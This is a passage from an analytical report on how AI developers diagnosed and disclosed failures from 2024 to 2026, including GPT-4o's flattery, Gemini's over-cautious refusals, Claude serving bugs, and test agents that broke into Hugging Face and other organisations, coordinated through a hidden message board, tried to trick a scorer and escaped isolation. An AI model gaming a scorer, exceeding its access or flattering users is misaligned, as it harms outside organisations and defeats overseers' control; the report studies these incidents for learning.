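| Gemini's images of people | About 2 Feb 2024 | Week of 19 Feb | 22 Feb | By 22 Feb | 23 Feb | Why the model grew too cautious |
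| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 Apr 2025 | Testers' doubts before launch; clear by 27 Apr | 27–29 Apr | By 29 Apr | 29 Apr; in more detail 2 May | How much each training change contributed |
| Grok on South Africa | 14 May 2025 | 14 May | 14 May | 15 May | 15 May | Who changed the prompt, and why |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 8 July | By 9 July | 12 July | Whether the model contributed |
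| Claude's serving faults | 5, 25 and 26 Aug 2025 | Early Aug | 28 Aug to 18 Sept | By 29 Aug | 17 Sept | Whether the compiler fault affected Sonnet 4 |
| Codex complaints | Unknown | About 15 Sept 2025 | Partial fixes from late Oct | By 24 Oct | 31 Oct | Whether quality fell overall |
| Claude Code's decline | 4 Mar, 26 Mar and 16 Apr 2026 | Early Mar | 7, 10 and 20 Apr | Early Apr | 23 Apr | Complaints that date from February |
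| ChatGPT's goblins | By Nov 2025 | Nov 2025 | Partly, from mid-Mar 2026 | By 29 Apr | 29 Apr | How much each stage of training contributed |

The next table gives each interval from the day the fault began. It lists overlapping faults separately and leaves out Codex because the start date of its problems is unknown.

| Fault | Where the published cause lay | Time until contained | Time until cause published |
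|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's nonsense | Serving code | About a day | 1–2 days |
| Gemini's images | Training | About 20 days | About 21 days |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Training | 5 days | 8 days; a shorter account after 5 |
| Grok on South Africa | Prompt | Hours | Under 2 days |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Code and prompt | 16 hours | 4–5 days |
| Claude: misrouted requests | Serving code | 30 days, longer on cloud platforms | 43 days |
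| Claude: corrupted output | Serving configuration | 3–8 days, depending on the model | 23 days |
| Claude: compiler fault | Serving code | 9–18 days, depending on the model | 22–23 days |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | Product setting | 34 days | 50 days |
| Claude Code: lost memory | Product code | 15 days | 28 days |
| Claude Code: length limit | Prompt | 4 days | 7 days |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Training | At least 3 months, and only partly | About 5 months or more |

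### Failures that anyone could recognise

The five quickest explanations concerned failures that a user could show in a screenshot. On 20 February 2024, for example, ChatGPT began answering in gibberish. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the company announced an investigation at 23:40 (apparently UTC) and reported seven minutes later that it had identified the issue. It published the cause about 25 hours after its first notice. An update meant to improve the user experience had led kernels to produce wrong results on certain GPU configurations, so the model picked slightly wrong tokens.

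In seven minutes, engineers could have noticed a recent update and suspected it, but they probably could not have worked out what the kernels were doing. "Identified" may therefore have meant only that they knew which update to undo. Sources also disagree about when the incident ended. OpenAI's status page records normal service from 07:14 on 21 February, whereas the technology news site Gizmodo put the resolution at 11:14 a.m. Eastern time, nine hours later.

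Google's Gemini image generator had been available for about three weeks when its historically inaccurate pictures of people spread online. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Google stopped generating images of people temporarily on a Thursday and published an explanation the next day. 9to5Google reported that Google had already made two shorter statements that week.

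Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model had also become much more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests. Google probably found the first cause quickly because the symptom resembled behavior it had deliberately trained for. Raghavan did not explain why the model had grown more cautious. According to Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff a broad set of repairs, including better evaluations and launch processes.

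OpenAI published two accounts of GPT-4o's flattery. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025, and by Sunday it knew the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started a rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the flattery to giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. A forum post that reproduces part of this account, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), dates it to 29 April.

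Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described a more complicated cause. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, found the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage.

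Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update because its evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. The diagnosis looks slower if counted from the testers' remarks than from the Sunday when the problem became clear.

The two Grok failures followed changes made only hours earlier. Someone made the prompt change that led to Grok's "white genocide" remarks at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, and the remarks stopped within hours. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI, Grok's developer, then ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before posting an explanation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) is timestamped 04:50 UTC on 16 May, so xAI published the cause less than 43 hours after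 the change.

xAI gave the time of the change to within minutes and admitted that someone had bypassed its review process. It did not name the person, as Gizmodo pointed out. A company that can date a prompt edit this precisely can often see which account made it, so the missing name may have been a decision about publicity rather than a failure of diagnosis. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025), and it left unclear whether the May change explained a reply in which Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll.

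In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Over the next few days, xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, offered three explanations:

- On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.
- On 12 July, the Grok team blamed a code update from about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which had brought old instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.
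- Also on 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. The news site Maginative quotes his post.

The Grok team's explanation has the best evidence. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the team says it ran multiple ablations, removing instructions to see which ones mattered, and names three lines. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are "politically correct", and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. But the team published no rates, and its tests don't rule out Musk's explanation, since the same lines might have done little harm with a different model.

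### Claude's three overlapping faults

Claude's failures in August and September 2025 took much longer to diagnose because three faults overlapped and none affected all users. Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from ordinary variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, by which time all three faults were active.

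From 5 August, Anthropic misrouted some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers caused many more requests to be misrouted. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

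**Corrupted output.** On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word or code might have an obvious syntax error.

New code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden bug in the TPU compiler, which translates a model's operations into instructions for the chip. Anthropic's account gives two dates for the new code, 25 August and 26 August.

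Users' reports contradicted one another. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got several bad answers in a row while others saw nothing unusual. Anthropic also ran Claude on three kinds of chips, and the faults produced different symptoms at different rates depending on the chip.

The order of events was misleading too. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two because the change was routine. The routing fault was already 24 days old. An engineer who checked only the previous week's changes would have found the traffic change that made the problem worse, but not the problem's origin.

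Anthropic's standard tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy controls also kept engineers from seeing some of the examples they needed, particularly from conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

The compiler fault was the hardest to reproduce, and an earlier repair had been hiding it. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and it added a workaround. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. Different parts of the program could therefore rank different tokens highest, which could cause the most probable token to be dropped.

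In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they believed they no longer needed. This exposed a second bug, in the approximate method the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug's behaviour also changed with the operations that ran before or after it and with whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail on one request and work on the next.

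Anthropic first observed the compiler fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code for that model on 4 September. It later noticed matching complaints about Claude Opus 3 and rolled back the code there on 12 September. It also suspected that Sonnet 4 was affected but could not reproduce the fault after extensive investigation. It rolled back the code for Sonnet 4 anyway, which protected users without establishing whether the model had been affected.

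The public statements changed as the investigation continued. By 29 August, Anthropic had announced that a faulty rollout had degraded Claude Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, according to a copy of its notice in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025). Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* put the duration at 56.5 hours. The dates match the corrupted-output fault, and the notice seems to have been right about Opus 4.1. But the same fault was still corrupting Sonnet 4's answers, and the routing fault was about to peak.

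On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported two bugs, with dates, and listed both as resolved. One appears to be the compiler fault, and Anthropic stated that it had affected some Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 as an affected model. By the full postmortem on 17 September, after eight more days of work, Anthropic was less certain about Sonnet 4 and wrote only that it believed the compiler fault "could have impacted" that model.

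Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on live systems and better debugging tools. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a Hacker News commenter, Mike Hearn, who objected that Anthropic seemed to lack unit tests, small automatic checks of individual pieces of code, and was relying on more evaluations instead. The objection seems fair for the compiler fault, since a test could compare the approximate method with an exact one. It is less convincing for the routing fault, which depended on how live traffic moved between servers.

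### Complaints about gradual changes

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming assistant, but found no single large cause. Public complaints increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025, although OpenAI's own use and main product metrics showed no immediate evidence of a problem. A dedicated team spent a working week proposing possible causes and testing them one at a time (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

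To simplify the system before testing, OpenAI moved all employees to the setup that customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of a product on or off). It also changed the feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had run the conversation.

The team found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex became less accurate when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for new text. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose made it switch languages mid-answer. The team ruled out several possible causes, including recent prompt changes and two extra newline characters in the model's input.

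A careful search can still miss a fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, outside developer johnzfitch writes that he found one in a Codex version released on 1 October 2025. He says he reported its cause on 8 January 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI published its findings. This is his own account, and it is unclear how many of the earlier complaints the fault would explain.

Six months after its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic again had trouble reproducing what users described, this time in Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the bug, which kept clearing the model's reasoning, had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. An unrelated internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic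 took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The reduction in default reasoning was different because Anthropic had made the change deliberately and explained it to users inside the product, so nobody had to search for the cause. Anthropic spent much of the next 34 days adjusting the interface so that users could see and change the setting, then reversed the decision after more complaints.

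Engineers found that the length limit was causing harm by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests. Weeks of testing before the release had missed the problem, so the delay came from the choice of tests.

Some complaints don't fit Anthropic's explanation. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. According to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she blamed updates from February in her report of 2 April 2026. But the earliest change in Anthropic's account dates from 4 March. She may have misdated the decline, or it may have had another cause.

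InfoQ reports that users also complained about Claude Code passing work to a cheaper model, which Anthropic's account does not mention. Another user claimed that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced it had removed them. He wrote a script to counteract five bad habits, and InfoQ treats the script's success as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. This result is weak evidence because it comes from one user who countered all five habits at once.

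OpenAI took longest to explain why ChatGPT overused the word "goblin". In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, staff found that ChatGPT was using the word 175% more often, but they did not consider this alarming. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and that a second analysis found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

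Researchers then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with either word higher. The pattern also spread to conversations without that personality, and OpenAI suggests that training the model on its own outputs reinforced it.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it showed the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. A training fault that takes months to explain can therefore pass into the next model.

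### Are prompt and code faults explained faster?

The evidence is mixed on whether developers explain prompt and code faults faster than training faults. They should be able to, because they can test prompt and code faults without retraining a model. The median time from a fault's introduction to a published cause was four to five days for the five incidents that developers traced to prompts, code or settings, and about 21 days for the three they traced to training. But if the faults in Claude and Claude Code are counted separately, the first group contains nine faults with a median of about 22 days, about the same as for training. Six of those nine faults come from two Anthropic postmortems, so neither comparison can support a general rule.

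How long an explanation took seems to depend more on the number of faults and how obvious they were than on whether they lay in training or in software. OpenAI and Google published the causes of the GPT-4o and Gemini failures within days of the problems becoming clear, although both causes lay in training. Anthropic took weeks to explain ordinary software bugs that degraded only some answers.

Explanations that trace a failure to a prompt or code tend to be more precise than those that trace it to training. xAI named three lines and OpenAI named faulty kernels, but OpenAI's account of GPT-4o only listed changes that may have contributed. The goblin account is similarly precise about a training reward, but it took months, and the habit was unusually easy to count.

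Some explanations describe when a failure happens but not why. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux responded to reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the deletions happened most often when users gave Codex full access without protective isolation. The model would try to redefine the home directory as a temporary folder and then delete the real home directory by mistake. Users can protect themselves with that information, but it doesn't show whether training made the mistake more likely.

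Prompt, code and training causes are also harder to separate than the intervals table suggests. Anthropic's length limit hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes, and the compiler fault appeared because engineers had removed a workaround for a different problem. A successful fix doesn't always identify the cause either. OpenAI used prompts to curb both GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5.5's goblins, but traced both to training.

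### Why published postmortems are a biased sample

Developers choose which failures to write about, and public attention affects the choice. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it was sharing more technical detail than it usually does. OpenAI published its account of the goblin failure days after its instruction to avoid mentioning goblins had appeared in public code, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

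Relying on published cases can bias the intervals in either direction. Developers may fix many small faults within an hour and never mention them, which would make the published cases slower than typical ones. They may also not disclose failures they can't explain, which would make diagnosis look more successful than it is. The nine cases aren't enough to determine which effect is larger.

Outsiders have verified few of the published causes. xAI put its revised Grok prompt online, but reproducing the July failure would also require the old code and the model. Anthropic's motives for clearing Claude Code's older reasoning are equally hard to check, because the bug would look the same whatever they were. The company wrote that it wanted to reduce delays and users' costs, while a Hacker News commenter whom InfoQ quotes suspected that it mainly wanted to reduce its own costs.

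Publication dates also reflect legal and public-relations decisions, which outsiders can rarely separate from the engineering. The date a developer publishes a correct cause therefore shows only that it knew the cause by then. Anthropic announced on 12 September 2025 that it had identified the root causes of Claude's problems, but published them in full five days later. It fixed the reasoning bug on 10 April 2026 and described it publicly 13 days later. Such delays may be partly due to checking the text, legal review, or waiting until every fault has a fix.

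LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that software developers need information during a failure, not a detailed account weeks later. The argument is persuasive for known symptoms and workarounds, which a company can share before it knows the cause. Early statements about causes are riskier. Readers of Anthropic's notice of 29 August 2025 could reasonably have concluded that Claude's problems were over, but the routing fault reached its worst hour two days later.

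## What was known day by day when agents broke into outside systems in 2026

People saw ChatGPT's gibberish and Grok's antisemitic posts directly, so OpenAI and xAI heard about them within hours. No user is watching when an agent breaks into another organisation's computers during a test, so the developer learns of it only if its own monitoring catches the agent or the victim traces the attack back. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both learned of such break-ins late. OpenAI's staff had several warnings but did not connect them, and Anthropic had no warning until it looked for break-ins itself.

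### Warnings at OpenAI before the break-in

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, 37 days after it discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages | No sign that anyone noticed |
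| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store and wrote files to Hugging Face by another route | Around this time, one team saw an agent using the notes, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced the activity to a hacking test but let the test run |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Found the administrator-level compromise on 5 July, rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July |
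| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Were still attacking OpenAI's own systems | Learned of Hugging Face's disclosure and asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research machines | Received an alert and began stopping the tests, but saw no link to Hugging Face |
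| 20 July | | Found the link and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Announced its role |
| 23–29 July | | Reported the research model's family shut down by 23 July, then found another checkpoint on 29 July |

After an alert on 27 June, responders worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the store both as a message board and as a route through the network. But the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. Eight days later, the leaders handling the compromise of the store did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although one team had seen it in late May and the June responders had described it correctly.

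OpenAI fixed the wrong thing, or at least did not fix enough. It removed shared credentials and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the rebuild cleared the agents' message board only as a side effect. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, the day after testing resumed, and had a new message board about 16 hours later.

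It is hard to know whether a better response would have prevented the break-in. Stopping the test on 27 June would not have removed the flaws in the software, some of which nobody had discovered yet. But a response team that knew agents had been cooperating for weeks might well have kept the tests switched off for longer. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

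OpenAI also reports that it preserved the compromised store's storage when it took the system offline on 5 July. The early messages disappeared from the live system, but copies may still exist in that storage. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from that period.

OpenAI noticed nothing during the break-in. It had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags misconduct, which it used on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had in early July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI improved their ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

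### How the two companies found the link

Hugging Face knew first that an attack had happened. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that the company's anomaly detection had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible, but suggested the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong. A developer was testing its own models with some safeguards deliberately switched off. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack only to an unnamed agent system.

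Hugging Face's early count of events was close to its later one because the company had recovered the agent's own logs. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's fuller reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. But on 16 July Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer data, and it later concluded that the only customer content accessed was five datasets.

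OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July after detecting unusual requests involving the software store's credentials. Responders began stopping the hacking tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of one of the underlying machines, but none of this indicated a connection to Hugging Face.

The link emerged the next day, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's software store and the same outside account. Willison's favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) is that OpenAI discovered it was responsible while trying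 to help clean up.

By then, each company held evidence that the other could have recognised. Neither has said publicly when Hugging Face first saw the name of OpenAI's store. They might have found the link a few days sooner if Hugging Face already had the name on 16 July and had shared it, or if OpenAI had offered more than a customer's enquiry on 17 July. Victims have a reason to withhold such details, because publishing them can warn an attacker who is still active.

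### What was public after 72 hours and 15 days

Counting from 20 July, 72 hours ended on 23 July and 15 days ended on 4 August. OpenAI released its first statement well within the 72 hours, describing its findings as preliminary, and later added dated updates above the original text (OpenAI, 2026).

| Question | Public by 23 July | Added by 4 August | Added or changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model", possibly among others | The second was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release | Only these two took part in the break-in; agents on a third model entered OpenAI's own systems on 19 July |
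| How did they reach the internet? | Through an unknown flaw in unnamed software | The software was Artifactory, a package store made by the company JFrog | Agents had first done this on 26 May |
| When did it begin? | No exact dates | Hugging Face dated the attack to 9–13 July | Agents began leaving notes in May; OpenAI found the compromised store on 5 July |
| How did agents cooperate? | Not explained by OpenAI | Not explained by OpenAI | Through a message board, used by about 1,200 agents |
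| Who else was affected? | Nobody named | Four accounts on four other services | See the later disclosures below |
| Why Hugging Face? | To steal the test's solutions | The same | Mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, according to Wijk and colleagues |

OpenAI first described the message board publicly on 5 August, one day after the 15-day mark, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. In the same talk, it revealed the signs of trouble in May and the compromise of its own systems in early July.

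At least some of this delay came from disclosure rather than diagnosis. OpenAI had known since 5 July that agents had taken over its software store, yet its statement of 21 July did not mention the takeover. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 24 July that Helen Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, wanted the company to share far more so that others could learn from the case.

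On 29 July, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI had still not revealed when it realised its models were responsible. Without that date, outsiders could not work out when a legal time limit based on awareness would have started to run.

OpenAI's own understanding was also incomplete. The transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues for their 5–6 August visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. A report filed on 4 August could therefore have included the earlier compromise and the main dates, but any account of how the agents behaved as a group would have been based on a minority of the evidence.

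### Which early statements changed

OpenAI's statement of 21 July contained few outright errors, but several sentences were misleading. For example, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". This was true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face, which it learned about from Hugging Face.

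The explanation for the attack changed most. OpenAI and Hugging Face both believed at first that the agents attacked to steal the answers to the hacking test. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the agents could already produce the answers. They told Forlini that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

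OpenAI only partly adopts this view in its two documents of 26 August. It agrees that most agents already had the right answer and feared that the scorer would reject it, but it still lists the search for solutions online as a primary driver. The two motives may have applied to different agents, or to the same agents at different times. The later explanation is better supported because it draws on the agents' written reasoning as well as on what they searched for. The agents' effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer.

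Containing the models took longer than OpenAI's staff first thought. By 23 July, they had reported that all work using the research model's family was shut down and its weights locked away. Two days later, the company stopped all training and use of the model behind the break-in and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. A report at 72 hours that the whole family was offline would therefore have been an honest mistake. A developer may hold many saved copies of a model, and it can shut down only those it knows are running.

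Hugging Face revised its account as well. Its reconstruction in late July said the agent had used a machine at Modal, a cloud company, as a base for the attack. On 29 July it clarified that Modal's own infrastructure had not been compromised and that a Modal customer had left an application open to the public. This mattered to Modal because the first version could have led its other customers to think they were at risk.

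As Forlini noted, OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, even in the full report. An outside investigator would want to see it, because in the break-ins involving Anthropic's models, the prompt's wording affected how often the models attacked.

### Why Anthropic's first count was wrong

Anthropic began investigating because OpenAI's announcement raised the question of whether Claude had done anything similar. No alert or complaint had prompted it. Anthropic started reading transcripts on Thursday 23 July, found some in which Claude may have reached the internet, and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By Friday it had identified three incidents. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular, which had built the tests, and began contacting the three affected organisations. It published its findings on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 runs.

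After 72 hours, Anthropic knew about three incidents and had not yet told any victim. By day 15, 7 August, it had told the public, but its count was too low. Later in August, while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation, Anthropic's staff found a set of runs that the July review had missed. One of those runs contained a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, 48 days after the review began.

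The mistake was in how Anthropic selected transcripts. It meant to examine every hacking test in which Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, it used an agentic search, in which an AI system decides where to look. The search left out some runs that had internet access, so the review of 141,006 runs could not have found any incidents in the omitted ones.

A large number of reviewed runs, such as 141,006, can make a search sound more complete than it is. Readers also need to know how much relevant material there was. The first transcripts that OpenAI selected for Wijk and colleagues had the same weakness, which the investigators discovered by comparing them with a separate record, the message board. Anthropic might have used network logs in a similar way. A log of which test machines had contacted outside addresses would have identified the missing runs whatever their transcripts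 looked like, provided that Anthropic or Irregular had kept one.

In July, Anthropic dated the earliest break-in to April, but the extra incident happened about three months before that. Including it raised the number of runs involved from six to seven and the number of models from three to four.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. They included many tests unrelated to hacking, as well as training runs and the logs of subordinate agents. The search had two stages:

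1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million for break-ins.

This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Rediscovering known cases is a useful check, but four cases are too few to show that the search misses almost nothing. A search with a 47% chance of catching each incident independently would still find all four about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic's conclusion also covers only cases at least as severe as the four, so less serious incidents may exist.

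The four incidents do not include the one that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic left that incident for a later assessment.

Anthropic says haste was one reason its search was incomplete and one reason it made claims in July about what the models had believed, which it later withdrew. Publishing early still seems the better choice, because the affected organisations could start repairing their systems in July rather than remain unaware for weeks longer while Anthropic completed the search. Anthropic also said in July that it was describing its "current understanding" and would update the post. The post would have been even more accurate if it had added that the search might have missed some runs.

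### Whether the victim or the developer knew first

Only approximate dates are known for the access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, and for the intrusions during tests of Google's Gemini. Both cases fit the pattern of late discovery.

| Incident | First occurrence | Who noticed first | When the developer learned | When victims or authorities heard from the developer |
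|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April for the earliest | Anthropic, in at least two of the three | 23–24 July | From 27 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Apparently Anthropic | August | By 9 September |
| Medicare portal access | June | Unclear | August | 10 September |
| Gemini test intrusions | May | Unclear | By September | Unclear |

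Hugging Face noticed first because it had automatic detection and the attack was enormous. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations that Claude had entered, and neither had noticed anything. Claude had got in by basic means such as weak passwords. An organisation with weak passwords may well have weak monitoring too, so a developer shouldn't take the absence of complaints as evidence that its agents have done no harm.

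In one case, automated security systems at the Python registry PyPI contained the damage without anyone diagnosing it. They removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, and PyPI's staff learned only later, from Anthropic, that an AI model was responsible.

The delays at Anthropic were long because nobody had checked the transcripts for internet access. The transcripts had existed since January or April. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the tests as they ran would have revealed the problem sooner. Once somebody checked, finding the first three incidents took about a day.

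OpenAI's delay between late May and early July came from a failure to connect signals it already had, which included an eyewitness team, an alert and a compromised server. A rule about who must be told of such signals and who can stop a test would have helped more than extra monitoring. Since then, OpenAI has introduced automatic alerts that page both researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

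Both companies were also slow to explain what had happened, but this delayed containment less. OpenAI stopped its hacking tests before it knew about the link to Hugging Face, and Anthropic stopped its own on the first day of its review. In July, OpenAI said that its agents were trying to get answers, and Anthropic said that Claude believed it was in a simulation. These explanations changed more by September than any other part of the companies' accounts.

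### Disclosures since September

The number of known incidents at OpenAI kept growing after the full report. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) carried an Associated Press report on 26 September that the company's agents had interacted with several American government websites in unexpected ways. That was 68 days after OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents had used the internet during training and testing.

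By 1 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). This figure can't be compared directly with the four accounts OpenAI reported in July, which related only to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said at the time that agents in other tests had used a few more accounts.

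On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports his allegation that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. No court has tested these claims, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. If the figures are right, anyone who relied on OpenAI's public statements in November would have known of about a third of the cases.

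The complaint also covers an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. During a training run, an agent allegedly got out of its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. California claims that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

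## How AI diagnosis compares with software outages and security breaches

OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in nine days after the attack began. Anthropic published the cause of Claude's 2025 compiler fault about 22 days after the fault appeared. Whether these delays are unusually long depends on how long other organisations take. Software operators and security teams have measured such delays for years, but their figures cover different intervals. Restoring a service, finding a cause and publishing it can happen days apart, so each delay has to be compared with others measured to the same step.

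### Three outages

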